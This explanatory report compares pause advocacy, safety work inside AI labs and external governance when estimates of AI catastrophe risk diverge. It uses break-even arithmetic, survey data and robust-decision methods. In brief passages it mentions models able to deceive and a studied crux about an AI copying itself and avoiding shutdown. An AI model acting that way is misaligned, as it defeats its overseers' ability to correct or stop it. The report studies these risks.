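# Choosing between pause advocacy, work inside AI labs and external governance when risk estimates diverge

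## The choice and why one risk estimate cannot settle it

Pause advocacy, inside steering and external governance are three strategies for lowering the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe, which here means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Pause advocacy is work to slow or halt frontier AI development, the building of the most capable systems, and includes public campaigning, lobbying and giving up one's own part in that development. Inside steering is work at a frontier AI company to make its systems and decisions safer. External governance consists of the laws, regulators, independent evaluators and agreements that constrain AI companies from outside without necessarily halting them. People who agree that the danger is real still disagree about which strategy deserves their time or money, partly because their risk estimates, the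 probabilities of catastrophe they state, differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

### The strategies and the people who choose among them

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is an example of pause advocacy. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far better than any human at nearly every mental task, until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (22 October 2025) reported that the nonprofit had gathered support from scientists and public figures. The statement has since drawn more than 71,000 signatures.

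Evan Hubinger's job leading alignment science at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is an example of inside steering. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. An example of external governance is a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that every frontier company admit a team of outside evaluators with access close to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and would report incidents. Anthropic accepted this voluntarily, and Amodei wants governments to require it of the other companies.

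The division over strategy became explicit in October 2025, when Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, sorted the AI safety community into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely" because it expects somebody to build it anyway, while Camp B wants no race. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply, rejected this framing. It distinguishes a plan to stop the race through international coordination (Plan 1) from a plan to make the transition go well even if the race continues (Plan 2), and argues that the two are compatible. On 12 September 2026, company heads themselves called for slower development. Amodei published the essay on pacing, and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it within nine hours.

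The three strategies do not correspond neatly to the two camps or the two plans. External governance includes both a treaty that halts development, which belongs to Plan 1, and a law that requires safety tests, which fits Plan 2. One person can also pursue several strategies at once. Amodei runs a frontier company, argues for a slowdown and asks for regulation, though "pacing" in the essay does not mean halting the training of models. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman also distinguishes pacing from stopping.

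The choice also depends on who is making it, because researchers, funders, companies and governments decide different things. A researcher decides where to work. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and left the industry, accusing both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence. Hubinger publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, but did not resign. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) traces the difference to the argument that if one company stops, whoever worries least will take the lead. Coxon no longer found that a good enough reason to stay.

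A funder can split its money between a campaign and a technical team in the same year. A company decides how fast to train models and when to release them, and it has a commercial stake in both decisions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for the race to slow down, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. A government can compel companies to act, which none of the others can do, but it also has to account for foreign developers its laws don't reach.

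### Expected value and the break-even sum

The standard way to choose between risky actions is to pick the one with the highest expected value. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability.

Suppose that a pause costs 3% of the future's value and removes three tenths of the risk. These numbers are invented, like those in all the worked examples that follow, and serve only to show how the reasoning runs. Give a future without catastrophe the value 1 and a catastrophe the value 0, and let *p* be the probability of catastrophe if nobody pauses. Then:

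- expected value without a pause: 1 − *p*
- expected value with a pause: 1 − 0.7*p* − 0.03
- gain from the pause: 0.3*p* − 0.03

The gain is zero when 0.3*p* = 0.03, so the pause pays off only if the risk exceeds 10%. Someone who puts the risk at 1% expects the pause to save 0.3% of the future's value at a price of 3%, a net loss of 2.7%. Someone at 50% expects it to save 15% for the same price, a net gain of 12%. The two reach opposite answers, and neither has made an error in reasoning. (The sum charges the 3% in every future, even one that ends in catastrophe anyway. If only the surviving futures bear the cost, the threshold falls slightly, to about 9.3%.)

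No single researcher or funder can order a pause, but suppose a donation raises the chance of one by a small amount *d*. Its expected benefit is then *d* × (0.3*p* − 0.03), which is positive or negative at the same values of *p* as before. Poor odds of success shrink the benefit without turning it into a harm. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* likewise argues that someone who thinks a plan very unlikely to work has no reason to call it bad if it would do good when it worked. The odds do affect how the donation compares with other uses of the same money. The reply claims that far more funding goes to Plan 2 than to Plan 1, and infers that an extra contribution to Plan 1 may do more good even in the eyes of people who place more hope in Plan 2. It gives no funding figures, so this inference depends on an impression of where the money goes.

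### What the sum needs besides a probability

A pause is worthwhile if the risk *p* is greater than *c*/*r*, where *c* is the cost of the pause and *r* is the share of the risk that it removes. An estimate of *p* therefore cannot settle whether to pause without estimates of *c* and *r*, and people disagree about those as well.

The cost of a pause is mostly delayed benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and the essay on pacing expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The share of the future's value lost to a delay depends on how much of the future one counts. For someone who counts the next thousand years, a two-year pause makes *c* 0.2% and the break-even risk 0.7%. For someone who counts only the next forty, *c* is 5% and the break-even risk is 17%. A person who thinks the risk is 5% would favour the pause on the first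 view and oppose it on the second. This difference is about ethics, so evidence about AI would not resolve it.

The share of risk removed, *r*, is even harder to estimate. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models could not yet deceive or act on their own well enough for researchers to learn much from them. By 2026 they could, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two of study might greatly reduce the danger. On that account, *r* rose from near zero to something substantial in three years. But *r* can also be negative. If American companies slow down by more than their lead over Chinese projects, those projects will overtake them, which Amodei considers a serious danger in itself. If a pause raised the total risk in this way, no value of *p* would justify it, and a higher *p* would make the pause more harmful.

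Even *p* depends on what people do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, since developers and governments can change the odds. At a protest outside Downing Street in September 2026, Joseph Miller, the director of Pause AI UK, said that a 10% chance of extinction was "somewhat optimistic" without a pause. Yet Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reported that Miller does not expect extinction, because he expects people to see the danger and stop. Someone who asked Miller only for an overall probability might hear a low number and assume he opposes a pause. The break-even calculation requires the probability if nobody pauses, and many published estimates do not specify such a condition.

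### Deep uncertainty

Expected value works well for ordinary risks, such as those faced by an insurer covering houses against fire. The insurer does not know which houses will burn, but it can estimate how many will from decades of claims, and a rival with the same records would reach a similar figure. Both also understand how smoke alarms affect the risk.

Under deep uncertainty, the parties do not know, or do not agree on, how actions lead to outcomes or how probable the inputs are. Both problems affect the choice between the three strategies. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, so *p* rests on judgment. The parties also disagree about whether a pause lowers the risk or hands the technology to a less careful developer, and more precise probabilities would not end this dispute about how actions lead to outcomes. There may also be possible outcomes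 that nobody has yet described.

Averaging the estimates does not settle the choice, because the averaging method can change the decision. In the example, the two people's estimates are 1% and 50%. Their ordinary average is 25.5%, well above the 10% threshold, so the pause goes ahead. Another common method averages the odds instead, by multiplying them together and taking the square root. Odds of 1 to 99 and 1 to 1 then give a pooled probability of about 9.1%, so the pause does not go ahead. Forecasters have reasons for preferring one method or the other. An average also hides how the two people differ on *c* and *r*, which may be their main disagreement.

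Probabilities are still useful to someone who is confident in all three numbers and answers to nobody else, since that person can do the calculation and act on it. Using them is harder for a foundation with a divided board or a government with a divided public, where acting on one person's estimate means overruling the others without evidence that would persuade them.

### Robust choices

Planners in other fields have faced this problem. When the Sacramento region drew up its 2016 transport plan, its planners could not know the price of fuel or the number of electric cars decades ahead, so they tested the plan against 10,000 modelled futures that combined such factors in different ways. Planners use such tests to find a robust choice, one that performs acceptably across a wide range of assumptions even if it is best under none of them.

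The table below extends the invented example to all three strategies. The last three columns show the net gain, as a percentage of the future's value, under three beliefs about the risk.

| Strategy, if it succeeds | Cost | Share of risk removed | Net gain at 1% risk | Net gain at 10% risk | Net gain at 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause advocacy | 3% | 30% | −2.7 | 0 | +12 |
| External governance | 1% | 20% | −0.8 | +1 | +9 |
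| Inside steering | 0.2% | 10% | −0.1 | +0.8 | +4.8 |

With these numbers, the best choice depends on the level of risk, so someone who trusts one estimate can choose by finding the range it falls in. Below 2%, none of the strategies is worth its cost. Steering from inside AI labs is best between 2% and 8%, external governance between 8% and 20%, and pause advocacy above 20%.

Someone looking for a robust choice first has to define an acceptable result. Suppose the choice must lose no more than 1% of the future's value if the risk turns out to be low, and secure at least half of the best available gain if the risk turns out to be 50%. Pause advocacy fails the first condition and work inside AI labs fails the second, so only external governance meets both. But if the risk is 50%, external governance gives up a quarter of what a pause would have gained.

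This result is fragile, however. If companies evade the rules and external governance removes only 4% of the risk, its gain at a 50% risk estimate drops from 9 to 1 and it fails too. If the chooser will accept a 3% loss in the low-risk case, pause advocacy passes. A robust choice therefore still depends on judgments about which futures to include and how much loss to tolerate. Its advantage is that people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% can sometimes agree on those judgments while still disagreeing about the risk.

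An analysis along these lines starts with the uncertainties, because the range of futures to test depends on how far apart the estimates are and why. It then examines each strategy and the ways it can fail. Next, it considers how the strategies interact, which the table above leaves out, since a campaign outside a company can strengthen or weaken the people inside it. After that, it sets out decision rules, some of which use regret, the gap in a given future between a strategy's result and the best available result. The test applies these rules across many futures to portfolios, which divide people, money or effort among the three strategies. The last step is adaptation, since a funder or a government can decide in advance which signposts, or observable facts, would lead it to change course.

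## How far apart the risk estimates are, and what the disagreement is about

Published medians for the chance that AI destroys or cripples humanity this century range from about 0.1% to 25%. Some of the spread comes from asking different people and some from asking about different events, so each figure has to be read alongside the question that was asked.

### The surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Participants included AI specialists and 88 superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting political and economic events a year or two ahead. They estimated the probability that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and that it would cause extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues,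 gives the AI specialists' median estimates as 12% for mass death and 3% for extinction, and the superforecasters' as 2.13% and 0.38%.

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences, and its 2023 survey reached 2,778 of them. Respondents assume that machines will at some point outperform human workers at every task, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Manifold's betting page on the next survey, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, reproduces the question. The median answer for the worst outcome was 5% in both 2022 and 2023. The question sets no date, and "extremely bad" can include outcomes short of extinction.

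The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly polls AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked again about the chance of AI causing the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, this time under two scenarios for AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. For 2030, the figures were 0.08% and 1%.

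People who work on existential risk give higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 attendees at a summit for leaders in the field estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25%, and the range was 5% to 95%. People who think the danger is remote are unlikely to choose a career working on it, so this group leans towards high estimates.

| Who answered | Event | Median |
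|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Same event | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Same event | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, no date | 5% |
| Leaders in existential risk, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
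| Panel experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100, slow progress | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | Same event, rapid progress | 10% |

This report's definition of catastrophe includes a permanent loss of control that most people survive, and only the summit question comes close to that definition. The drop in the experts' estimates from 12% in 2022 to 10% or 2% in 2026 doesn't establish a trend, because the panels and the conditions differ.

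Some headlines concern much smaller disasters. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reported that 272 experts consulted by two research groups at MIT judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic. To count as catastrophic, a risk had to cause a million deaths, civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, or $100 billion in losses, which a single severe hurricane has exceeded.

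Risk estimates can depend as much on how the question is asked as on the event. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the general public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in one version of the survey and 1 in 15 million in another. The versions differed in the example probabilities they showed and in whether people answered in percentages or odds. Experts may be less suggestible, but the tournament's briefing material may have influenced them too, since it listed seven earlier AI forecasts, four of which were 5%.

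The press often confuses forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive with estimates of its risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) deals with arrival. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as affordable AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all their non-physical work. If the panel agrees before 2100 that such AI exists, the median expert expects that agreement in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave far lower odds of extinction than experts did, so forecasters who expect AGI early don't necessarily think the risk is high.

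### Eight weeks of argument

The simplest explanation for the gap between experts and superforecasters was that they had not listened to each other. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists with knowledge of AI, many of whom were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Several in this group also had strong public records in short-term forecasting.

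Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours taking part and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, debated on a forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's position. By the end, each side could state the other's best arguments roughly as the other would have.

Participants estimated the chance of an "existential catastrophe" from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, so part of this small convergence came from the news.

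The participants and organisers also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change the long-run forecasts. They collected about 250 ideas, asked everyone for quick forecasts on 33 of them, and explored a few more questions in greater depth. The crux that would do most to bring the two sides together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a model able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. The concerned group gave this a 25% chance and the sceptics 1%. If it happened, the median sceptic's estimate of existential catastrophe would rise tenfold, to 1%. But weighted by how likely each answer was, learning the result would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

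The two groups would mostly change their risk estimates in response to different developments. Concerned participants would respond most to whether respected alignment researchers changed their minds, whether major powers went to war, and what METR found. Sceptics would respond most to new technologies capable of killing everyone, AI swaying a democratic election, and other superforecasters changing their minds. Several popular topics, including faster economic growth and a legal requirement to test models before release, made no difference to the median person in either group.

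Longer-term forecasts explained more of the disagreement. Both groups expected AI to surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. They also gave similar odds, 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics, that AI would do humanity severe harm within a thousand years through extinction, a population crash or widespread misery. But they differed on timing, as the concerned group's median estimate for the year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Much of the dispute is therefore about how fast the world can change and whether people would notice the danger and respond in time.

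The study later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). Its size and recruitment are both limitations. The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so the width of the gap between their estimates reflects who was invited and is less informative than how little the gap closed.

### Why lasting disagreement matters

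Two people may have different estimates because they have seen different evidence, in which case talking should bring their estimates closer. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes the mathematician Robert Aumann's theorem that rational agents with identical priors (the probabilities they held before seeing any evidence) must end with identical probabilities once their current estimates are common knowledge among them. If their estimates still differ, at least one condition has failed. They may not be fully rational, may not trust each other's stated figures, or may have started from different priors.

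The collaboration suggests that the two groups disagree because they started from different priors. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones extinct, as when humans spread across the continents and large mammals died out. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. There is no shared record of past AI transitions that could show which starting point is better, and the best question the participants could devise for 2030 would close only a twentieth of the gap between their estimates. The disagreement counts as deep uncertainty because neither side knows of evidence that will soon settle it.

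A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* argued that the sceptics are clever people with excellent forecasting records, and that a long argument that fails to persuade such people is probably wrong. The commenter added that AI safety researchers have more to lose by changing their minds, since they would be among the most important people in history if they were right. This is a fair reason to give the sceptics some extra weight, but nobody has a record of forecasting as far ahead as 2100. The sceptics' records come mainly from questions that resolve within two years, and in one large forecasting project the average question stayed open for 214 days.

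Scholars also often fail to converge when they argue. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers in various fields who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% called it complicated. Stubbornness therefore explains some of the persistent disagreement, and one side may well be right. But a funder or minister watching from outside cannot tell which side that is, and has seen more discussion do very little to resolve the disagreement.

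Governments tend to plan as though they knew how likely each risk is. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method as ranking risks by likelihood and impact, then preparing for those at the top of the list. Pandemic influenza headed the United Kingdom's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting plans did not allow for a virus that spreads through people without symptoms, as COVID-19 did. The UK's national assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, however likely they are, which excludes much of the AI debate.

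A single percentage also mixes chance with ignorance. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die. Suppose you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. You might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, based on the faces you've seen, but it could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6, depending on the other three. Lohn proposes asking experts for three numbers that add up to one: *C*, how far the evidence supports catastrophe; *N*, how far it supports safety; and *I*, the share they don't know. The implied probability of catastrophe is *C*/(*C* + *N*).

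On this scheme the two camps could agree completely about the case for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence for safety. A sceptic with *C* = 0.0005 and *N* = 0.4995 arrives at 0.1%, while a worried colleague with the same *C* but *N* = 0.0015 arrives at 25%. Lohn doubts that the real participants fit this pattern, since each camp had its own positive argument, but nobody asked them the extra question that would show whether they do.

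### Four quantities behind one number

The choice between strategies turns on several probabilities that a headline figure merges:

- *a*, the risk if the race continues
- *b*, the risk after a pause
- *s*, the chance that alignment succeeds within a short lead, before competitors catch up
- *w*, the chance that a pause can be won and enforced

The headline risk is then *wb* + (1 − *w*)*a*, where *a* depends on the chance of successful alignment, *s*. In a simple version, successful alignment removes the danger and failed alignment leads to catastrophe with probability *f*, so *a* = (1 − *s*)*f*.

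Take two invented people, Ana and Ben, who would both answer "20%" in a survey.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if the race continues (*a*) | 30% | 18% |
| Risk after a pause (*b*) | 5% | 38% |
| Chance that alignment succeeds within a short lead (*s*) | 40% | 80% |
| Chance that a pause can be won and enforced (*w*) | 40% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe if alignment fails (*f*) | 50% | 90% |
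| Headline risk | 20% | 20% |

Ana thinks a pause would give researchers the time they need. Ben thinks any pause that governments could enforce would bind the careful companies and let a careless foreign project finish first. (Both leave aside the risk that a pause never ends.)

Ana and Ben have the same overall risk estimate, but it leads them to different work. Raising the chance of a pause by ten percentage points lowers Ana's overall risk by 2.5 points and Ben's by 2. Raising the chance that alignment succeeds by ten points lowers Ana's by 3 and Ben's by 8.1. Rules that make a failed alignment effort less likely to end in catastrophe, for instance by letting a regulator block a dangerous model, would lower *f*. A ten-point cut in *f* would lower Ana's risk by 3.6 points and Ben's by 1.8. Ten points may be much harder to gain in one place than in another, so Ana would have to ask which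 shift is easiest to achieve, while Ben can rule out pause advocacy without making that comparison.

None of the surveys above collected all four quantities from the same people. The adversarial collaboration came closest, because Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to estimate the risk if various events happened by 2030. The median chance given to a six-month pause was 5% in the concerned group and 3% among the sceptics. Concerned participants put the risk of existential catastrophe at 9% with a pause and about 22% without one. Both groups gave a 5% chance that the alignment problem would be solved by 2030, and the concerned group put the risk at 2% if it was. The sceptics' estimate stayed near 0.1% whether or not either event happened.

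The difference between 22% and 9% does not isolate the benefit of a pause, because most participants seem to have imagined the whole world in which a pause occurs. In that world, governments have probably become alarmed and are doing other useful things too. The same caution applies to the 2026 panel's 2% and 10%, because progress may be slow due to technical difficulty rather than a treaty.

One sceptic in the collaboration thought the split hardly mattered, because a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying are both "too damn high" and should bring the same policy response. That is right for a policy with small downsides, but a policy with downsides as large as those of the pause in the earlier break-even calculation would be justified at 25% and not at 1%.

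### What optimising models make of the spread

Economists and philosophers have built models that calculate the best amount or timing of AI development for a given level of risk. In a 2024 model by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction (summarised in Bostrom 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*).

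Let *g* be the growth rate with AI, *δ* the yearly risk, and *v* the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. One more year of AI raises consumption by the fraction *g* and puts everything at risk with probability *δ*. Continuing is worthwhile as long as *g* is greater than *δv*, so the planner should stop when

*v* = *g*/*δ*.

As people get richer, further consumption adds less to their lives, but being alive is worth as much as ever. So *v* rises and eventually reaches the limit.

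Suppose *g* is 10%, *δ* is 1% and *v* starts at 6. The planner stops when *v* reaches 10. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being (economists call this log utility), *v* rises by 0.1 a year and the AI runs for 40 years. People end up about 55 times richer, at a 33% cumulative risk of extinction. If the benefit of extra consumption fades faster, with a curvature of 2 in place of 1, the planner stops after four and a half years and accepts a risk of about 4%. If the yearly risk doubles to 2%, the limit falls to 5, below the starting value of 6, and the planner never switches the AI on under either assumption.

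Doubling the risk is thus enough to change the answer from 40 years of AI to none, and the surveys disagree by a factor of a hundred or more. The answer is just as sensitive to how much people value wealth, which AI forecasting cannot determine. Bostrom adds that the tolerable risk rises greatly if AI also reduces mortality. The basic model assumes that a single planner decides when AI runs, so it leaves out rivals. It also leaves out the benefit of safety research done while the AI is off.

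Bostrom's own model counts years of life. It adopts a person-affecting view, which considers only people who are alive now, and it assumes they have an average of 40 years left. A superintelligence that ended ageing would extend this to about 1,400 years, the lifespan implied by a healthy 20-year-old's yearly risk of death. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching at once increases life expectancy when

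(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%. By this rule nearly everyone in the surveys, sceptical or concerned, should want superintelligence in preference to never having it.

The result depends on the 1,400-year figure. With a gain of 20 years, a case Bostrom also considers, the cut-off falls to 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives a ten-year increase in life expectancy under rapid progress. That increase would replace the 1,400 years with 50 and lower the cut-off to 20%, the same as the concerned group's final median in the adversarial collaboration.

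Few people propose never building superintelligence, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. During each year of waiting, about 2.5% of people die, assuming they have 40 years left on average. On these assumptions, another year's delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by more than roughly 2.5% × (1 − *x*), where *x* is the current risk. At a 20% risk, the reduction must be more than about two percentage points a year.

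Suppose the risk in the model starts at 50%. If research reduces it by a tenth of its current level each year, the best delay is about nine years. If research halves it each year, the best delay is about four years. If research reduces it by only 1% a year, it is best to launch immediately, because waiting achieves too little. If the risk starts at 1%, it is best to launch immediately in all three cases. The disagreement over risk therefore matters for timing, but so does the speed of safety research, for which the surveys above give no figure. For many parameter settings, Bostrom favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, and he warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

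*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* sets aside a planned analysis from the standpoint of all future generations, according to a preface to the online version. That standpoint can reverse the conclusion, and Bostrom cites his own earlier work in which very long delays were best if they lowered existential risk. In the discussion below the paper, some readers also objected that living people care whether their children and humanity survive, which a count of life-years misses. Others pointed to outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view might be one component of a sound ethics and was worth working out by itself, but he did not endorse it as the whole.

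*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* produced a smaller number than the previous model. It found that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who want to survive should gamble more. A company or government that makes this calculation for itself may therefore deploy AGI earlier than everyone else would want.

### What averaging hides, and why people do it anyway

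Many analysts combine the estimates into one, but the result depends on the method, as in the earlier example of 1% and 50%. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, used a geometric mean to combine estimates of 10%, 2% and 0.8% for an unintentional biochemical disaster into 2.6%. An ordinary average gives 4.3%.

When a group splits into two camps, its combined estimate may match no one's view. At the end of the adversarial collaboration, every sceptic's estimate was 2% or lower and every concerned participant's was 2.4% or higher. The median for all 22 people was therefore 2.2%, between the two camps, while the mean was about 12%. Inviting a few more people from either side would have moved the median into that camp's range.

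Lohn shows that even when two experts roughly agree, the same pair of estimates can combine into a figure well above or well below both, depending on what the rest of each expert's confidence represents. In his example, one expert is 15% confident in a catastrophe and the other 20%. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, and the experts have independent evidence, their cases reinforce each other and the combined confidence is 32%. If the remainders represent evidence of safety, that evidence adds up too, and a standard rule gives 4.2%.

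A table of medians also omits each expert's own uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts made up about half of the total variation in their forecasts across all questions. The other half came from uncertainty within each expert's forecasts.

There is still a good case for averaging. The squared error of an average equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their estimates, so it is never larger than the expected squared error of a randomly chosen member of the group. If the truth is 10% and two people say 4% and 24%, their average of 14% is closer than either. The average can do worse than the best member, but an outsider rarely knows who that is. A funder who simply follows the experts is also choosing weights, because this gives the superforecasters a weight of zero.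 For someone who maximises expected value and thinks each camp equally likely to be right, the ordinary average is the correct probability to use, provided that acting takes the same resources and has the same effects in both camps' views.

Averaging the parts of Ana's and Ben's estimates gives a 25% chance of a pause, a 24% risk if the race continues and a 21.5% risk after a pause. Combining these averages gives an overall risk of 23.4%, although Ana and Ben each estimated 20%. The averages also suggest that a pause hardly matters because it would reduce the risk by only 2.5 percentage points, whereas Ana expects it to cut the risk by 25 points and Ben expects it to add 20.

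If each is equally likely to be right, pausing now has an expected benefit of 2.5 points. But a government that could first find out who was right, and pause only if it was Ana, would expect a benefit of 12.5 points.

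## What pause advocacy does and where it can fail

A campaign for a pause lowers the risk of catastrophe only if several steps all succeed. The campaign has to alarm enough people, and their concern has to give politicians a reason to act. Politicians then have to pass a law or sign an agreement, inspectors have to be able to catch anyone who breaks it, and researchers have to use the extra time to make AI safer.

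Suppose there is a 30% chance of enough political will, a 40% chance that it leads to an agreement, a 60% chance that the agreement holds and a 70% chance that researchers use the time well. These invented figures give about a 5% chance that all four happen. Raising the first chance by ten points would add 1.7 points to the total, while raising the last by ten would add 0.7. If every step is equally easy to improve, effort helps most at the least likely one. A company that stops its own training skips much of this sequence, so the odds depend heavily on which kind of pause a campaign asks for.

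### Four kinds of pause

An indefinite halt stops the largest training runs, the computations that produce new frontier models. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, proposed one at the DealBook Summit in New York in November 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *DealBook AGI panel* that Hendrycks would exempt narrow systems such as voice models and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model. During the halt, companies could still sell inference, meaning the use of models they have already trained, and would make those models more secure and help patch critical infrastructure.

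A verified slowdown binds both the United States and China and lets each check that the other is complying. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the two governments use such a slowdown to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

A unilateral pause is a halt by one company or country without a promise from the others to stop too. It is conditional if work resumes when the others do not follow. The blogger Scott Alexander calls the campaign for unilateral pauses "SURA", short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition, which covers companies, countries and individual employees who stop regardless of what their competitors do. Alexander opposes SURA but supports a global pause.

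People often answer a proposal for one kind of pause with an objection to another. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a mock dialogue from March 2026, the supporter proposes that the United States and China both stop training new models, and the opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead, which is an objection to a unilateral pause. The supporter concedes that China might refuse to sign an agreement for a two-sided pause, or might sign and then cheat.

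### From public concern to political will

Events in the autumn of 2026 give some evidence about the early links. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* noted that the company heads' calls for slower development came soon after a researcher resigned from Anthropic. *So where's this AI thing going?*, a guide to AI risk written for the public that autumn, credits Jacob Coxon's resignation statement and an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist with widening the range of views people can express without seeming extreme.

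The order of events doesn't prove that the resignation prompted the executives to speak, because they had other reasons to do so. Experts and former government evaluators interviewed for PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the two companies were also seeking public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own oversight.

Hendrycks told the DealBook panel that the midterm elections showed how strongly voters feel about AI, and that politicians in Washington can now discuss a pause openly. He used to favour narrow technical rules, but says the companies blocked them for years and that the country now needs "a more blunt intervention". The panel's moderator said that Hendrycks had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours before the event.

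Policymakers can discuss a pause and still be far from voting for one. In *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, White described mixed reactions among policymakers to the September appeal, and TechRadar reported that China called it a "Cold War tactic". If a slowdown requires China's agreement, a campaign that Chinese officials see as a way to hold their country back does little to achieve it.

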